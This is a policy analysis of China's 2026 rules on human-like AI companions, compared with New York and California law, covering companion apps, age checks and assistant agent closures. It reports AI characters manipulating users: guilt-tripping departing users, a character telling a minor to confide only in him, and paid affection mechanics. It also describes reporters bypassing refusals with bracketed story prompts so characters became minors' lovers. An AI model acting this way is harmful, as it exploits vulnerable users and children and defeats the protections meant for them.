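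### The New York and California definitions

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Xin counts them among the world's first laws specifically for such products. The definitions below are from the versions that first took effect.

New York's definition covers systems that are designed to simulate a lasting human relationship and that remember past exchanges to personalise the conversation, ask emotional questions the user did not prompt, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. California's looser definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship across several interactions.

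Both laws have express exclusions, which Dong and Wang summarise. New York leaves out:

- customer service systems that only provide information about a business, its products or a customer's account;
- systems that their makers mainly design and promote for efficiency, research or technical help;
- tools that a business uses only internally.

California leaves out:

- bots that serve only a function such as customer service or technical help;
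- characters in video games that keep to the game and cannot discuss high-risk subjects;
- voice-controlled devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

The Measures contain no equivalent to the idea of an unprompted emotional question. The idea is useful because it separates systems that respond to a sad user from systems that ask about the user's feelings unprompted. An inspector can also check for such questions in a short trial, without reading anyone's private chats. California's definition is much broader because it depends on what a chatbot is capable of. Singer and Sheehan still find both laws somewhat ambiguous about general chatbots that people use for company.

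That ambiguity is less of a problem for companies in the United States. New York mainly requires them to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours after that, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A company unsure whether the law covers it can simply comply. In China, complying would mean taking on the much heavier duties of a provider, so an overly broad definition does more harm there.

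The laws also differ in who decides unclear cases. In New York the attorney general can sue, and in California users who have suffered actual harm can also sue, according to Xin. Judges will therefore have to interpret the two states' definitions if a company contests them. In China, the officials who review assessments or call a company in will normally decide first.

### Three cases under every test

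The first case for comparing the tests is a retailer's customer service bot. When it detects that a customer is angry about a lost parcel, it softens its tone and apologises. It keeps nothing once the matter is closed.

The second is a general assistant with memory. For three weeks a woman writes to it every night about a breakup. It remembers her former partner's name and what she said the night before, and it comforts her, but it never raises the subject first. The company promotes it as a helper for any task.

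The third is a "boyfriend" a user set up inside an assistant by giving it a name, a personality and a shared past. It remembers her, says it missed her, and starts each evening by asking how she feels. Both the assistant and the boyfriend run on a language model without a separate emotion detector.

| Test | Customer service bot | Assistant and the breakup | Custom "boyfriend" |
|---|---|---|---|
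| Hong's three conditions | Yes: it detects anger and changes its reply | Only if the model's built-in reading of mood counts | Only if the model's built-in reading of mood counts |
| Dong and Wang's four signs | No | Probably: three signs, but not the purpose | Yes: all four |
| Dong and Wang's redraft | No: a task tool | Probably not: a relationship is not its main function | Yes: a virtual companion |
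| Han Kun's three elements | No: a one-off exchange | Probably, if its steady manner counts as a personality | Yes |
| Sang's two features | No | Unclear: memory but no set role | Yes |
| New York | No: excluded | Probably not: no unprompted emotional questions | Yes |
| California | No: excluded | Probably: it can meet social needs over many conversations | Yes |

Hong's conditions give the odd results. They cover the apologetic bot, which Article 2 was plainly meant to exclude, and they treat the assistant and the AI boyfriend alike. Requiring continuity would exclude the bot. Whether the test covers the boyfriend would still depend on what counts as recognition, so it also needs a rule that a language model's built-in reading of mood is enough. With both changes, Hong's test would come close to Han Kun's elements.

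The other tests give the same results for the bot and the boyfriend, but different results for the woman with the breakup, largely because they treat purpose differently. Under Dong and Wang's four signs, a service can qualify without a relational purpose. Under their redraft it cannot, unless "feature" is read broadly, so their two tests give opposite results for the same assistant. The New York result depends on who takes the initiative. If the assistant started asking her each evening, unprompted, whether she was still sad, it would have all three New York features, and the company would have to rely on its claim that it sells an efficiency tool.

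Interpretations also differ on how long the interaction must last. Suppose she talks to the assistant about the breakup for five hours on one night and never mentions it again. Dong and Wang describe continuity as an interaction over many turns with the same user, and five hours of conversation could meet that description. Han Kun has long-term companionship in mind, so one night would probably be too short. California's definition refers to a relationship across several interactions, although a chatbot only has to be capable of such a relationship. The Chinese wording of Article 2 also fits a bond over weeks better than one long night. Nobody has proposed a minimum number of days, and any number would be arbitrary, but a company building an automatic check will have to choose one.

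The three-week case seems more likely than not to be covered by Article 2 as currently worded. The exchange continues over time, its subject is emotional throughout, and comfort is close to the article's examples of care and support. The company's best argument is that a helpful, even-tempered assistant does not simulate a natural person's personality. That argument gets weaker as developers give their assistants more recognisable personalities.

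### Design, marketing or use?

These disagreements stem from a choice about which evidence to use. An inspector could reach different conclusions about the same app by looking at how the company built it, how the company sells it, or what people do with it.

Marketing is the easiest evidence to check. A provider that advertises a girlfriend who never forgets can hardly deny that it offers companionship. But the absence of such marketing doesn't show that a service isn't a companion, because a company can delete the word "girlfriend" from its app store page and leave the character unchanged. New York's exclusion for efficiency tools partly guards against this by requiring a system's design to match its promotion. Under the Measures, a label alone does not exempt a service, so marketing seems useful mainly as evidence against a provider.

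A test based on design has a practical advantage that the proposals mostly don't mention. The safety assessment and the app store's check both happen around launch, when no one has used the product for long, so a test based only on use would give no answer when the company first needs one. Memory, a set role, unprompted messages and an affectionate manner can all be examined before launch, and the provider controls all of them.

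Some design choices are stronger evidence of continuous emotional interaction than memory or a role. Xin cites a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Some apps replied that the user was leaving too soon, suggested that the user was neglecting them, pressed for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. A customer service bot has no reason to do this, so an inspector who finds such replies has good reason to think the provider intended the emotional bond.

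But a test based on design alone would miss differences in how people use the same assistant. The assistant in the breakup case may have the same memory and manner when it helps a programmer who never mentions her feelings. A rule aimed at behaviour, the compromise that Singer and Sheehan suggested, would protect the woman in the breakup case without affecting the programmer.

Judging each conversation separately would suit only some of the duties. A company can start showing reminders that its system is an AI, or watching for signs of crisis, in the middle of a conversation. Other duties apply to the whole service, so they require a decision about the service as a whole. A company cannot sensibly wait until a user has sent many sad messages before asking for an emergency contact, and an app store cannot check conversations one at a time.

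To find out which users are in a continuous emotional interaction, a provider would also have to analyse the emotional content of everybody's chats, including those of people to whom the Measures turn out not to apply. Cruder figures are less intrusive but provide weaker evidence. Ma considers time spent, turns per day, the share of emotional words and the share of use at night as possible measures of excessive flattery, and finds them all indirect. They are also only indirect measures of continuous emotional interaction. A student revising until 2 a.m. and a lonely man talking to a virtual wife until 2 a.m. look alike on time spent, turns per day and night use, and a novelist drafting a love scene could match the man's share of emotional words.

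Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that whether a platform has done its duty depends on whether its design draws users into continued interaction and deeper dependence, and whether it acts effectively once it finds a risk. Pop-ups and a minors' mode alone are not proof, Yao said. Yao was talking about whether services already under the rules comply, but the same questions, in the same order, would work for deciding which services the rules cover.

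A regulator could judge a product by its design at launch and reassess it if people use it in ways the design did not suggest. It would treat a new service as covered if the service combined a persona, memory and unprompted emotional contact. A general assistant with only some of these features could start outside the rules, but would be covered once its provider knew that many people were using it for lasting emotional support and kept the features that sustain this use. Article 2 allows this approach because its exclusion does not depend on the provider's intention. The CAC would still have to decide how many such users are enough, since a few among many millions can't be enough to make an entire assistant a covered service.

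## Which companion and role-play apps are covered?

Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao are among the clearest examples of covered services. ByteDance, the owner of Doubao, runs Maoxiang, and the AI developer MiniMax runs Xingye. Zhumengdao belongs to the online-fiction company China Literature, according to the business newspaper Economic Observer. Lawyer He Qianggao told the newspaper that a product with role-play, emotional companionship or virtual lovers falls directly under the Measures. A legal commentary on the draft, CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, named nearly the same products. The final text added a continuity requirement, which these apps meet by design.

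### How the apps' features fit the definition

Users pick a ready-made character or create one by setting its looks, personality and background, then shape its behaviour by talking to it. Beijing Daily, which tried several of the apps in July 2026, found them strongly game-like because each character has a back story and the user plays a part in it. The persona has the personality traits and communication style that Article 2 requires.

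The apps often simulate thinking patterns too, though these are harder to identify. Many characters describe their own feelings in brackets between lines of dialogue. When a reporter from Southern Metropolis Daily declared love to a character in the app Talkmaker, the reply mentioned the character's reddening ears and its effort to stay calm. A provider whose characters describe their feelings this way would struggle to argue that they simulate only a way of talking.

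Much of the continuity comes from the characters' memory of earlier conversations. A woman who had created an AI lover told China News Weekly that she once mentioned her love of crayfish. When she asked a week later what to have for lunch, the AI suggested crayfish. She doubted that a living person would have remembered. Some characters also contact users first. A school student told Economic Observer that she had unlocked voice calls started by her character. She said users can unlock more functions, such as company at bedtime, by chatting steadily or paying. In an app called Youguang, characters' replies include a note that their affection for the user has risen by one point.

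Xingye sells extras for its characters, and Maoxiang offers a subscription to users who want to keep chatting. After about ten exchanges with a new Xingye character, Beijing Daily's reporter saw a notice that the character's files held new secrets, perhaps about the user. Opening them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan (about 60 US cents). Diamonds also bought outfits, a record of a love confession, or a look at the character's private memos. A Maoxiang user told Economic Observer that the character's "energy" runs out after 15 to 20 minutes. The user can then wait, watch advertisements or subscribe for 25 yuan a month.

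Some role-play involves little emotion. Zhumengdao offers a farming simulator and a simulator of life in the Tang dynasty, and neither would obviously meet Article 2 on its own. The app is still covered because it also offers romantic characters. The founder of a failed companion company, whose product was mainly for overseas users, told Economic Observer that many people open a string of characters and type a line or two at most. Such light use isn't a continuous emotional interaction, but it doesn't take an app outside the rules because the provider still offers that kind of interaction.

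### Virtual intimate relationships

Article 14 treats some covered services more strictly than others, depending on the user's age:

| User's age | Virtual partners and relatives | Other covered services |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | Banned | Allowed with a guardian's consent |
| 14 to 17 | Banned | Allowed, with the protections for minors |
| 18 and over | Allowed | Allowed |

The consent rule for children under 14 also applies to the handling of their personal information. CGTN (2026), the English-language state broadcaster, calls the consent "explicit", but the Chinese wording in Beijing News has no equivalent word.

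Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults form attachments to AI more easily because it is always available, patient and compliant. Yet the Measures allow older adults to have virtual partners and relatives. Dong and Wang find the Measures' way of identifying vulnerable people too simple and propose also considering a user's mental state. The Measures bar a contented 17-year-old from having a virtual boyfriend but allow a severely depressed adult to have one. The proposal would address this mismatch, but providers would have to assess their users' mental health, which is far more intrusive than asking for a date of birth.

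The list of virtual relatives and partners is open-ended, so other relationships could also count as intimate, though friendship probably doesn't. Friendship is the most obvious form of companionship, and if Article 14 banned virtual friends for minors, the separate rule on other covered services would apply to little else. App developers seem to agree. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026) describes a companion app that mostly recommends romance in adult mode and friendship stories in minors' mode.

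A virtual teacher that becomes a pupil's confidant falls under the Measures, so a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent to use it. But it does not count as a virtual relative or partner.

Fictional heroes are harder to classify because a conversation can change their role. Talkmaker's mode for minors offered the Monkey King and a hero from the Ultraman series, both ordinary children's characters. Southern Metropolis Daily's reporters found that they could turn such characters into intimate partners by typing instructions about the relationship, which a provider would miss if it approved characters by name.

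The ban appears to cover elder-brother characters, since an elder brother is a relative, but Chinese speakers also call older male friends and boyfriends "elder brother". In the newspaper's tests of minors' modes, three apps refused to play a parent, while a Maoxiang character agreed to be "dad" and told the user to confide only in him. At least five apps, including Zhumengdao, immediately accepted the role of elder brother or sister. Beijing Daily found many "brothers" and "guardians" under the romance label, some with hundreds of thousands of conversations. Providers would be safest treating any sibling role as a virtual relative and checking for romance whatever the character's title.

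Refusing a single request is not enough either. Several apps turned down a request for a boyfriend because the user was too young or because the user and the character had just met. The reporters then typed in brackets that time had passed and the pair had grown fond of each other. Several characters accepted this as part of the story and carried on as lovers. No app stopped because the user had earlier said they were a minor.

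### How can a provider know a user's age?

Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classifies Article 12 as a user identification requirement, and Article 14 calls for effective steps to recognise minors. A provider can ask for a birth date, check an identity number or infer age from the conversation, but each method has different weaknesses.

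Children can lie about their birth date. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten apps just before the Measures took effect, and only Talkmaker and Zhumengdao had any way to verify identity. Most of the others required only a phone number and a code, and one, Pengpeng, let people start a romance without an account.

Identity numbers are more reliable, but a child can borrow a parent's. Beijing Daily found young users discussing this online, and some hoped the apps would not add face scans. The schoolgirl in 羊城派's report, in her last year of junior high, had three adult accounts and one minor's account on her companion app. She said adult mode had no time limit. Industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested that platforms look for accounts active mainly after school and in the holidays, then ask for confirmation or a face scan. That would catch some borrowed identities, but platforms would have to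 collect even more data about everyone.

Apps can infer a user's age from chats without seeing documents. Zhumengdao asked for an identity check as soon as Southern Metropolis Daily's reporter claimed to be a 12-year-old pupil. Maoxiang showed one user a warning after a conversation about growing taller, but users could close the warning and continue. Beijing Daily's reporter could do so even after claiming to be 13. Such a warning can hardly count as an effective step, because the user has plainly told the provider their age and the provider does nothing further.

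### What the apps changed in July 2026

Beijing Daily tested five companion apps as the Measures took effect:

| App | Identity check on new users | What users in minors' mode could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | Not at sign-up | See some characters, but not chat with those tested |
| Xingye | Not at sign-up | Use a few characters after giving a guardian's details; no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
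| Zhumengdao | Not at sign-up | Use a few characters for 40 minutes a day |
| MoMood | Yes, for adults | Practise English or get emotional guidance, according to Southern Metropolis Daily |
| EVE | Yes | Nothing, because the app accepts only adults |

The three best-known apps had the weakest checks at sign-up. But once an app had verified someone as a minor, that status was hard to undo. One young user said long-standing characters disappeared from the account and were no longer available to chat.

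Zhumengdao added the most detailed limits. It capped minors' payments at 50 yuan each and 200 yuan a month, and it divided minors into three age groups: up to 8, 9 to 15, and 16 to 18. The middle group includes children on both sides of 14, the legal cutoff for guardian consent. This isn't a problem if the app obtains consent for everyone in the group, but recording a guardian's details would not by itself count as consent.

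One of the few characters still open to the 9-to-15 group was a "praise simulator". Two days earlier, Southern Metropolis Daily had reported that this character, in minors' mode, agreed to be the user's partner and demanded a vow of faithfulness. Zhumengdao may have changed the character after that report. If not, a known fault remained despite the shorter list of characters.

Maoxiang and Zhumengdao also introduced the two-hour reminder. AI labels were still hard to see in several apps. A Beijing Daily reporter opened dozens of characters and found the notice in small, pale text that was nearly invisible against the pictures. The reporter also called the number Xingye published for complaints about harmful content and heard a recorded message that the line was out of service.

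On 15 July, Beijing News found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints platform. This count is a weak measure of harm because the search covered more than the companion apps, and "agent" can also mean a work tool. One user complained of paying for an "AI girlfriend" with unlimited chat and then having to buy a higher tier. Another, who claimed to be a minor, had paid to unlock a custom companion. The app then kept demanding changes to the character and reduced its paid functions, without notice or any way to reach customer service. If that companion was romantic, the provider had to withdraw it from a minor. The Measures contain little on refunds or notice when a provider restricts a character but keeps the rest of the service running.

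Stricter rules did not reduce demand for these apps. According to Beijing Daily, people who lost their characters on Doubao and Qwen discussed moving to Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and the smaller Yuni Neko, while app makers bought advertisements to attract them. MiniMax told Economic Observer that it had prepared a compliance plan and did not intend major changes to its business.

### Removals, closures and inspections

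The best-documented removal came before the Measures took effect. On 28 May 2026, the internet office of Yuhang district in Hangzhou said it had pressed the operator of the companion app EchoMe to withdraw it from the app stores and correct its faults. The operator prepared a version with identity checks for adults, but the app was still not in the stores on 21 July, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May to make changes and had reopened by mid-July.

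Shanghai's regulators announced on 26 June that they had removed more than 14,000 unlawful agents during a campaign against abuses of AI, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. It is unclear from that total how many were companions. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July, one day before the Measures took effect. Its customer service called the closure a normal business adjustment. The timing suggests the new duties played a part, but the company did not say so.

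These actions all came before 15 July, so the regulators must have relied on older rules, and none of the cases shows how they will use the penalties in Article 30. The CAC's four-month campaign to protect minors, announced in July, comes closer to showing this. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, its second stage includes checks on how users enter and leave minors' modes, whether those modes contain addictive features, and whether app stores' sections for minors list unsuitable apps. Inspectors making these checks would find several of the faults that reporters found in July.

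Safety assessments are much harder to find because providers do not have to publish them. Maoxiang and Xingye each averaged over 100,000 daily users in May, so both were large enough to need an assessment.

### Do the rules restrain manipulation or companionship itself?

Zhong Lun lawyers Fang, Dong and Yuan (2026) take the milder view in *AI Companionship Without Manipulation*, describing the Measures as a framework for safe relationships with AI. Han Kun likewise says the Measures mainly target the way human-like systems can induce people to act or feel. The text supports this view well. It allows adults to have virtual partners, and Article 6 encourages companionship for old people, which a law hostile to emotional bonds would be unlikely to do.

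The scope of Article 8 depends on whether it contains one ban or three. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) translates it as three separate bans on over-catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and harming real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* presents a single ban on catering to users in ways that cause dependence and damage their relationships. If the bans are separate, a very agreeable character could break the rule without harming anyone. The wording in Southern Metropolis Daily favours the narrower, single ban, because it puts the damage to relationships in a closing phrase with no "or" before it, which reads more naturally as a result of the earlier conduct.

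Critics can reply that people use these apps because the characters are agreeable. Xin says that research generally describes bonds with chatbots as a pseudo-intimacy marked by accommodation and affirmation. The school student who unlocked voice calls had been bullied over a problem with her legs, and she gave her character a basic instruction never to look down on her. A postdoctoral researcher told China Daily that only AI supported her immediately and unconditionally. Neither was looking for a companion that argued, sulked or was busy, though one might be healthier for them.

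The business case is also fragile. Sexual content is illegal in China, and the founder of the failed company said that the remaining users were reluctant to pay and that at most about 30 percent of them returned the next day. According to Sixth Tone, MiniMax removed an earlier companion app, Glow, from several app stores in 2023 over pornographic content. Its product manager said that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. In the first three quarters of 2025, Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned about 7.6 million US dollars from purchases and subscriptions, about 40 percent of their revenue. Regulators would threaten part of that income if they treated locked secrets and paid confessions as manipulation.

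But providers can separate those paid features from companionship more easily than the critics suggest. A character can comfort someone without charging them to unlock a secret about them. Zhang Shule proposes offering subscriptions with clear prices for characters that pass review, and temporarily banning free openings with paid unlocking for characters that strongly push users to spend. Economic Observer describes overseas apps whose characters message absent users to ask whether they have found someone else. A Chinese provider could drop such messages and still offer a warm, attentive partner.

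Dependence is a harder problem when the chatbot uses no such trick. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that the Measures target emotional dependency itself, apart from what a chatbot says. China Daily reported that Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old office worker, turned to a chatbot because she could talk to it at any hour and her boyfriend sometimes stopped replying. She became anxious whenever she could not reach it, and later returned to counselling. Nothing in her account suggests that the chatbot pleaded with her or charged for affection. Once the provider of a covered service noticed signs of dependence, it would have to remind her that she was talking to an AI. Zhang Linghan, who heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that there is no numerical standard for when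 providers have induced addiction or when a user's emotions call for human intervention.

Even a well-timed reminder would not address the reason for her attachment. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek social comfort. The Measures place duties on providers, who can make a companion less demanding but cannot give its user a human friend who is available late at night.

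## Are general assistants such as Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek covered?

In June and July 2026, three of China's biggest assistants, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, withdrew their "agents". These were characters or helpers with a fixed role and manner, which users could pick from a list or set up themselves. The ordinary chat window, where people ask for a recipe or a translation, stayed open.

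The Measures give the companies good grounds for treating general assistants and companion apps differently. But the rules may still cover ordinary chat in some cases, since some people use a plain assistant much as others use a companion app.

### What closed, and when

| | Yuanbao | Qwen | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Mid-June | 4 July | Evening of 3 July |
| Closing date | 30 June | 10 July for human-like and user-made agents, 15 July for all agents | 15 July |
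| Old conversations | Hidden at closing, then cleared | Inaccessible after closing, then deleted | Viewable until 15 October |
| Replacement | None | None | New agents in Maoxiang |

Press reports give different dates for Qwen because Alibaba sent out two messages. The newspaper report *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (羊城晚报, 2026) covers both, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same sequence. Qwen had already begun to wind the feature down by 1 July, when Phoenix's technology site reported that users could no longer create agents there.

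On the afternoon of 15 July, Beijing News reporters could still use the recommended agents in Doubao and Qwen, but Doubao no longer let them finish creating a new one, and Qwen displayed a closure notice. By the evening, the agent tab had disappeared from Doubao.

The technology news site IT之家 reports in *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) that ByteDance told Doubao's users they could create new agents in Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. Economic Observer describes this as a partial data transfer that left out the memory of past conversations. By either account, a user's companion in Maoxiang would lack that history. One user tried Maoxiang as a substitute and gave up, partly because of its advertisements and unfamiliar interface.

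Alibaba offered Qwen's users no replacement but made it easier to save old chats than Doubao did. IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026) describes a button for exporting each agent's conversations and a page where users could copy the agent's settings. Doubao's users had to take screenshots or share selected messages as text. One of them, who had talked to an agent for more than a year, told Economic Observer she expected to have to select tens of thousands of messages by hand.

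Article 20 requires advance notice but sets no minimum length. Doubao's users had twelve days, and Qwen's had six before the first group of agents closed. Economic Observer writes that ByteDance would destroy all unsaved data after 15 October, but in its notice ByteDance said only that it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users could no longer view or restore them in Doubao.

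It is unclear whether any of the three companies had brought its agents back by December 2026. In July, Southern Metropolis Daily asked Alibaba and Tencent whether they would restore the agents that only did tasks, and neither had replied by publication.

### Why the companies closed them

ByteDance attributed the closure on Doubao to a "product function adjustment", and Alibaba attributed the one on Qwen to "function upgrade and maintenance". Neither explanation mentions the Measures. But Alibaba called the first group of agents to close "human-like interaction" agents, using the same Chinese phrase (*nirenhua hudong*) as the title of the Measures. The shared wording and the 15 July closing dates make a coincidence very unlikely.

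A ByteDance employee told Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct reason, because the compliance demands were very high and the risk was too great. This is the most direct evidence available, although the employee is anonymous and neither Doubao nor Qwen answered the newspaper's questions. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), from the policy consultancy Trivium China, also attributes both closures to the new rules.

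However, the Measures did not require any company to close its service. Adults may still use AI companions, and MiniMax kept Xingye open. The Measures alone therefore don't explain why three rich companies withdrew rather than comply.

Someone who works in content safety for AI products told Southern Metropolis Daily that Alibaba and ByteDance had not finished the new safety assessments in time. That would explain a pause better than it explains the plans to delete users' data, which suggest that neither company expected to reopen the same service soon. Trivium China describes Qwen's agents as offline until Alibaba works out how to comply, so Alibaba may have intended to start again with new agents.

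The ByteDance employee instead cited the difficulty of review. Users had made huge numbers of agents for widely varying purposes, and the employee said a platform could hardly check them to the required standard before and during use. Zhu Keli, founder of a research institute on the new economy, told Beijing News much the same.

In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 9 requires technical controls and staff suited to the service's type, size and users. The Measures do not expressly require a platform to approve every character in advance, but it must keep virtual partners away from minors and respond when a user talks of suicide. Both duties require some knowledge of what its characters are doing.

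The expected cost may also have been too high in one respect. Economic Observer says a human must take over the conversation when a user shows signs of self-harm. Article 13 requires the provider to step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but it does not mention staff taking over the chat. A company that budgeted for such staff at Doubao's scale would have planned for more than the text requires.

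Money is also a factor. The report on Phoenix's technology site repeats another outlet's argument that character agents produce many short, scattered exchanges, which use a lot of computing power and earn almost nothing. A person at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told Economic Observer that free chat used to be worth the cost. When it was all text, 100 million tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure use) cost only a few dozen yuan, and companies gladly gave that away in return for training data. Images and sound have since made each exchange far more expensive.

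The consent rule for training on sensitive personal information makes that trade less attractive too, since intimate chats are likely to contain plenty of it. Meanwhile, ByteDance had found a possible source of revenue in office work. On 24 June it launched a professional version of Doubao at 68 to 500 yuan a month (about 10 to 75 US dollars), according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *就在本月15日！豆包、千问：智能体功能将下线*.

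Regulators were also acting against agents under older rules. On the day of Doubao's notice, Shanghai's internet regulator published a post praising agents as a key form of AI product. 证券时报 describes the post, then reports that agents on some platforms had impersonated official bodies, offered vulgar role-play or taken personal information without permission. 羊城晚报 reports that MiniMax had already removed "undressing" tools and gambling agents during Shanghai's campaign against AI abuses. Running an open marketplace for agents therefore carried regulatory risk even without the Measures.

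Doubao and Qwen already faced cost and enforcement pressure before July, but neither pressure explains why they chose the same day. Most likely, the Measures determined the date, while high costs and low income made closing an easy decision. A Xinhua commentary on 21 July treated the closures as voluntary and as evidence that the industry was coming to agree on compliance.

### Why task-oriented agents closed too

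Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao also removed agents that were plainly tools, although Article 2 excludes work assistants and study aids that involve no continuous emotional interaction. To explain this, the ByteDance employee gave the example of agents for practising a spoken language, which some users "trained" into romantic partners. An agent used in this way no longer qualifies for the exclusion.

This undermines the compromise of keeping the tools and deleting the companions. Alibaba did sort its agents, closing the human-like and user-made ones five days before the rest. But an agent's name and instructions show only what its creator intended. A platform would also have to monitor conversations, or limit what a tool can do, for example by making a tutoring agent refuse romance and forget personal matters after each lesson.

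The closures did not mean that the companies were giving up agents in the technical sense. Huang Wenhong, the government-affiliated researcher quoted by Science and Technology Daily, describes an agent as something close to a digital employee that breaks a job into steps, uses tools and follows the work through to the end. Doubao's professional version runs on what ByteDance calls an agent model, which plans projects and processes files. ByteDance began charging for that kind of agent three weeks before it closed the feature that Doubao called "agents".

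### Does coverage attach to an app or to a function?

The text of the Measures suggests that the duties apply only to the part of an app that provides the emotional interaction. This is more sensible than letting one romantic character bring all of Doubao under the Measures, which would require ByteDance to collect an emergency contact from someone who only wanted a translation.

Article 22 also requires a safety assessment when a provider adds functions of this kind. Latham & Watkins applies this to features that a company adds to existing services in general. The wording alone could refer only to new features in existing companion apps, but the broader reading is better because Article 22 has a separate item for major changes to covered services through new technology.

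Other provisions in City-Yuwa's translation fit this approach. Article 24 lists restricting functions among the steps a provider can take when it discovers a major safety risk. Article 25 refers to apps that provide covered services, wording that allows for the same app to provide other services too. Article 2 defines a kind of service and does not mention apps.

App stores, however, can act only against a whole app, not a single tab. If Doubao had kept its companion characters and failed to complete their assessment, a store could have suspended an app with 345 million monthly users, most of whom had presumably never talked to those characters.

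### Is ordinary chat outside the rules?

One argument for leaving general assistants outside the rules is that Article 2 excludes question answering, study and work, which make up most of what people do with Doubao or Qwen. Xinhua also describes the rules as excluding "task-oriented" AI. If every assistant with a pleasant manner counted, the Measures would cover nearly the same chatbots as the 2023 generative AI rules, and the five departments would have had little reason to write a separate definition.

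The companies closed the agents and left the main chat running, which also suggests that the main chat is not covered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a covered service may lawfully stay open. Providers don't have to publish their safety assessments, so an outsider cannot tell whether ByteDance has assessed Doubao's main chat. The closures reflect the companies' own judgement of their risk, which no regulator has publicly confirmed.

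The case for covering general assistants rests on how users become attached to AI. In a commentary for 法治日报, Cui Jingzi describes services that combine emotion recognition and simulated empathy with a record of the user's history and preferences. Their personalised replies lead people to expect the trust and give-and-take of a human relationship from a machine. A general assistant that keeps such a record and simulates empathy could have the same effect, even without a character's name and back story.

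Chen Zihan, writing in the same newspaper, sees the Measures as a shift from governing content to governing relationships, so that the design of the interaction and the goals of the service also matter. On this view, an inspector could not tell from Qwen's replies alone whether the Measures cover it, even if every reply were kind and harmless.

Some users value assistants for comfort. When Doubao's agents closed, Beijing News quoted a person who had used the app for almost a year and found it very good at consoling people. That person may have meant a custom agent rather than the main chat, and nobody has published figures on how many people use each for comfort.

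Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of the same assistant. The exclusion exempts ordinary question answering but not a long series of emotional conversations.

### Doubao, function by function

The default chat is the hardest part of Doubao to bring under Article 2. It has a recognisable tone, but when it helps a user with a tax form, it is not imitating a person's character and thinking in any strong sense. Cosmetic changes make little difference to whether an assistant is covered. Tencent added eyes to Yuanbao's logo in March 2026, and DoNews, a technology news site, called the new version more human-like, but a logo is not evidence of how the assistant behaves over a month of conversations.

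Voice calls alone don't bring an assistant under the rules either, because Article 2 treats audio like any other medium. A learner can practise English aloud every day without any emotional interaction. But spoken replies carry warmth, hesitation and laughter, which make the imitation of human communication more convincing. An assistant that answers its user's calls is also easier to defend as a tool than one that calls the user at bedtime.

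Memory has the largest effect on continuity. The same software may store details that help with tasks, such as unfinished work or a nut allergy, and details that let the assistant resume an emotional conversation, such as last night's argument with a husband.

Each of Doubao's agents had its own memory, IT之家 reports, so a user could switch between them without mixing up the conversations. A user's history with a virtual boyfriend, for example, could stay separate from their chats with a homework helper. ByteDance removed these separate relationships when it closed the agents, but the notice does not limit what the main assistant may remember.

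Cui proposes giving users clear, independent settings for the core features that affect the strength of an emotional bond. This would suit a mixed-use assistant such as Doubao, because someone could keep its memory for work and switch off its memory for private troubles. The Measures do not require such settings, and a company would need to separate the two kinds of memory before it could offer the choice.

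User-made agents are the part of these assistants that the rules most clearly cover. Doubao's users could set an agent's identity, tone, field of expertise and way of speaking, which are close to the simulated features listed in Article 2. Companies also supplied some popular characters. In June, Yuanbao users complained about losing Xiangliu, a character from the franchise *Lost You Forever* (长相思), according to Southern Metropolis Daily.

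The same tool also makes agents that only do tasks. But a company that lets the public build any character, gives each one a lasting memory and knows that many users build romantic companions is still offering a covered service. Its duties would apply at least to the companions, which it would have to identify among the other agents.

### DeepSeek and role-play without a character marketplace

DeepSeek's assistant has no marketplace of characters, so it had nothing comparable to close in July, and reports on the closures do not name it. People mainly use it to get answers and help with work, so it fits among the excluded services more clearly than Doubao did when Doubao still had its agents.

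A user can still describe a boyfriend in an ordinary chat and ask the model to play him. Anyone who saved a character's settings from Qwen before 10 July can do this easily, because the same text will work as a prompt in almost any chatbot. If the user keeps returning to one long conversation, the earlier messages provide some of the continuity that a memory feature would.

DeepSeek could reasonably argue that it does not provide a companion service in this case. The user wrote the personality, and the company supplied only a general model, without ready-made romantic characters or rewards for daily chats. Under Article 2, coverage depends on what a service provides to the public, and one person's unusual use is weak evidence of that. The argument would be much weaker if DeepSeek promoted such uses, saved the character between chats or had it message the user first.

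This kind of role-play is outside the rules, so a person who moves a virtual partner from Doubao to a plain chatbot loses the two-hour reminder and the emergency contact that a covered service would have to provide. Closing the agents may therefore have moved some of the most attached users to services with fewer safeguards, although no one has counted them.

### Moving companions into a second app

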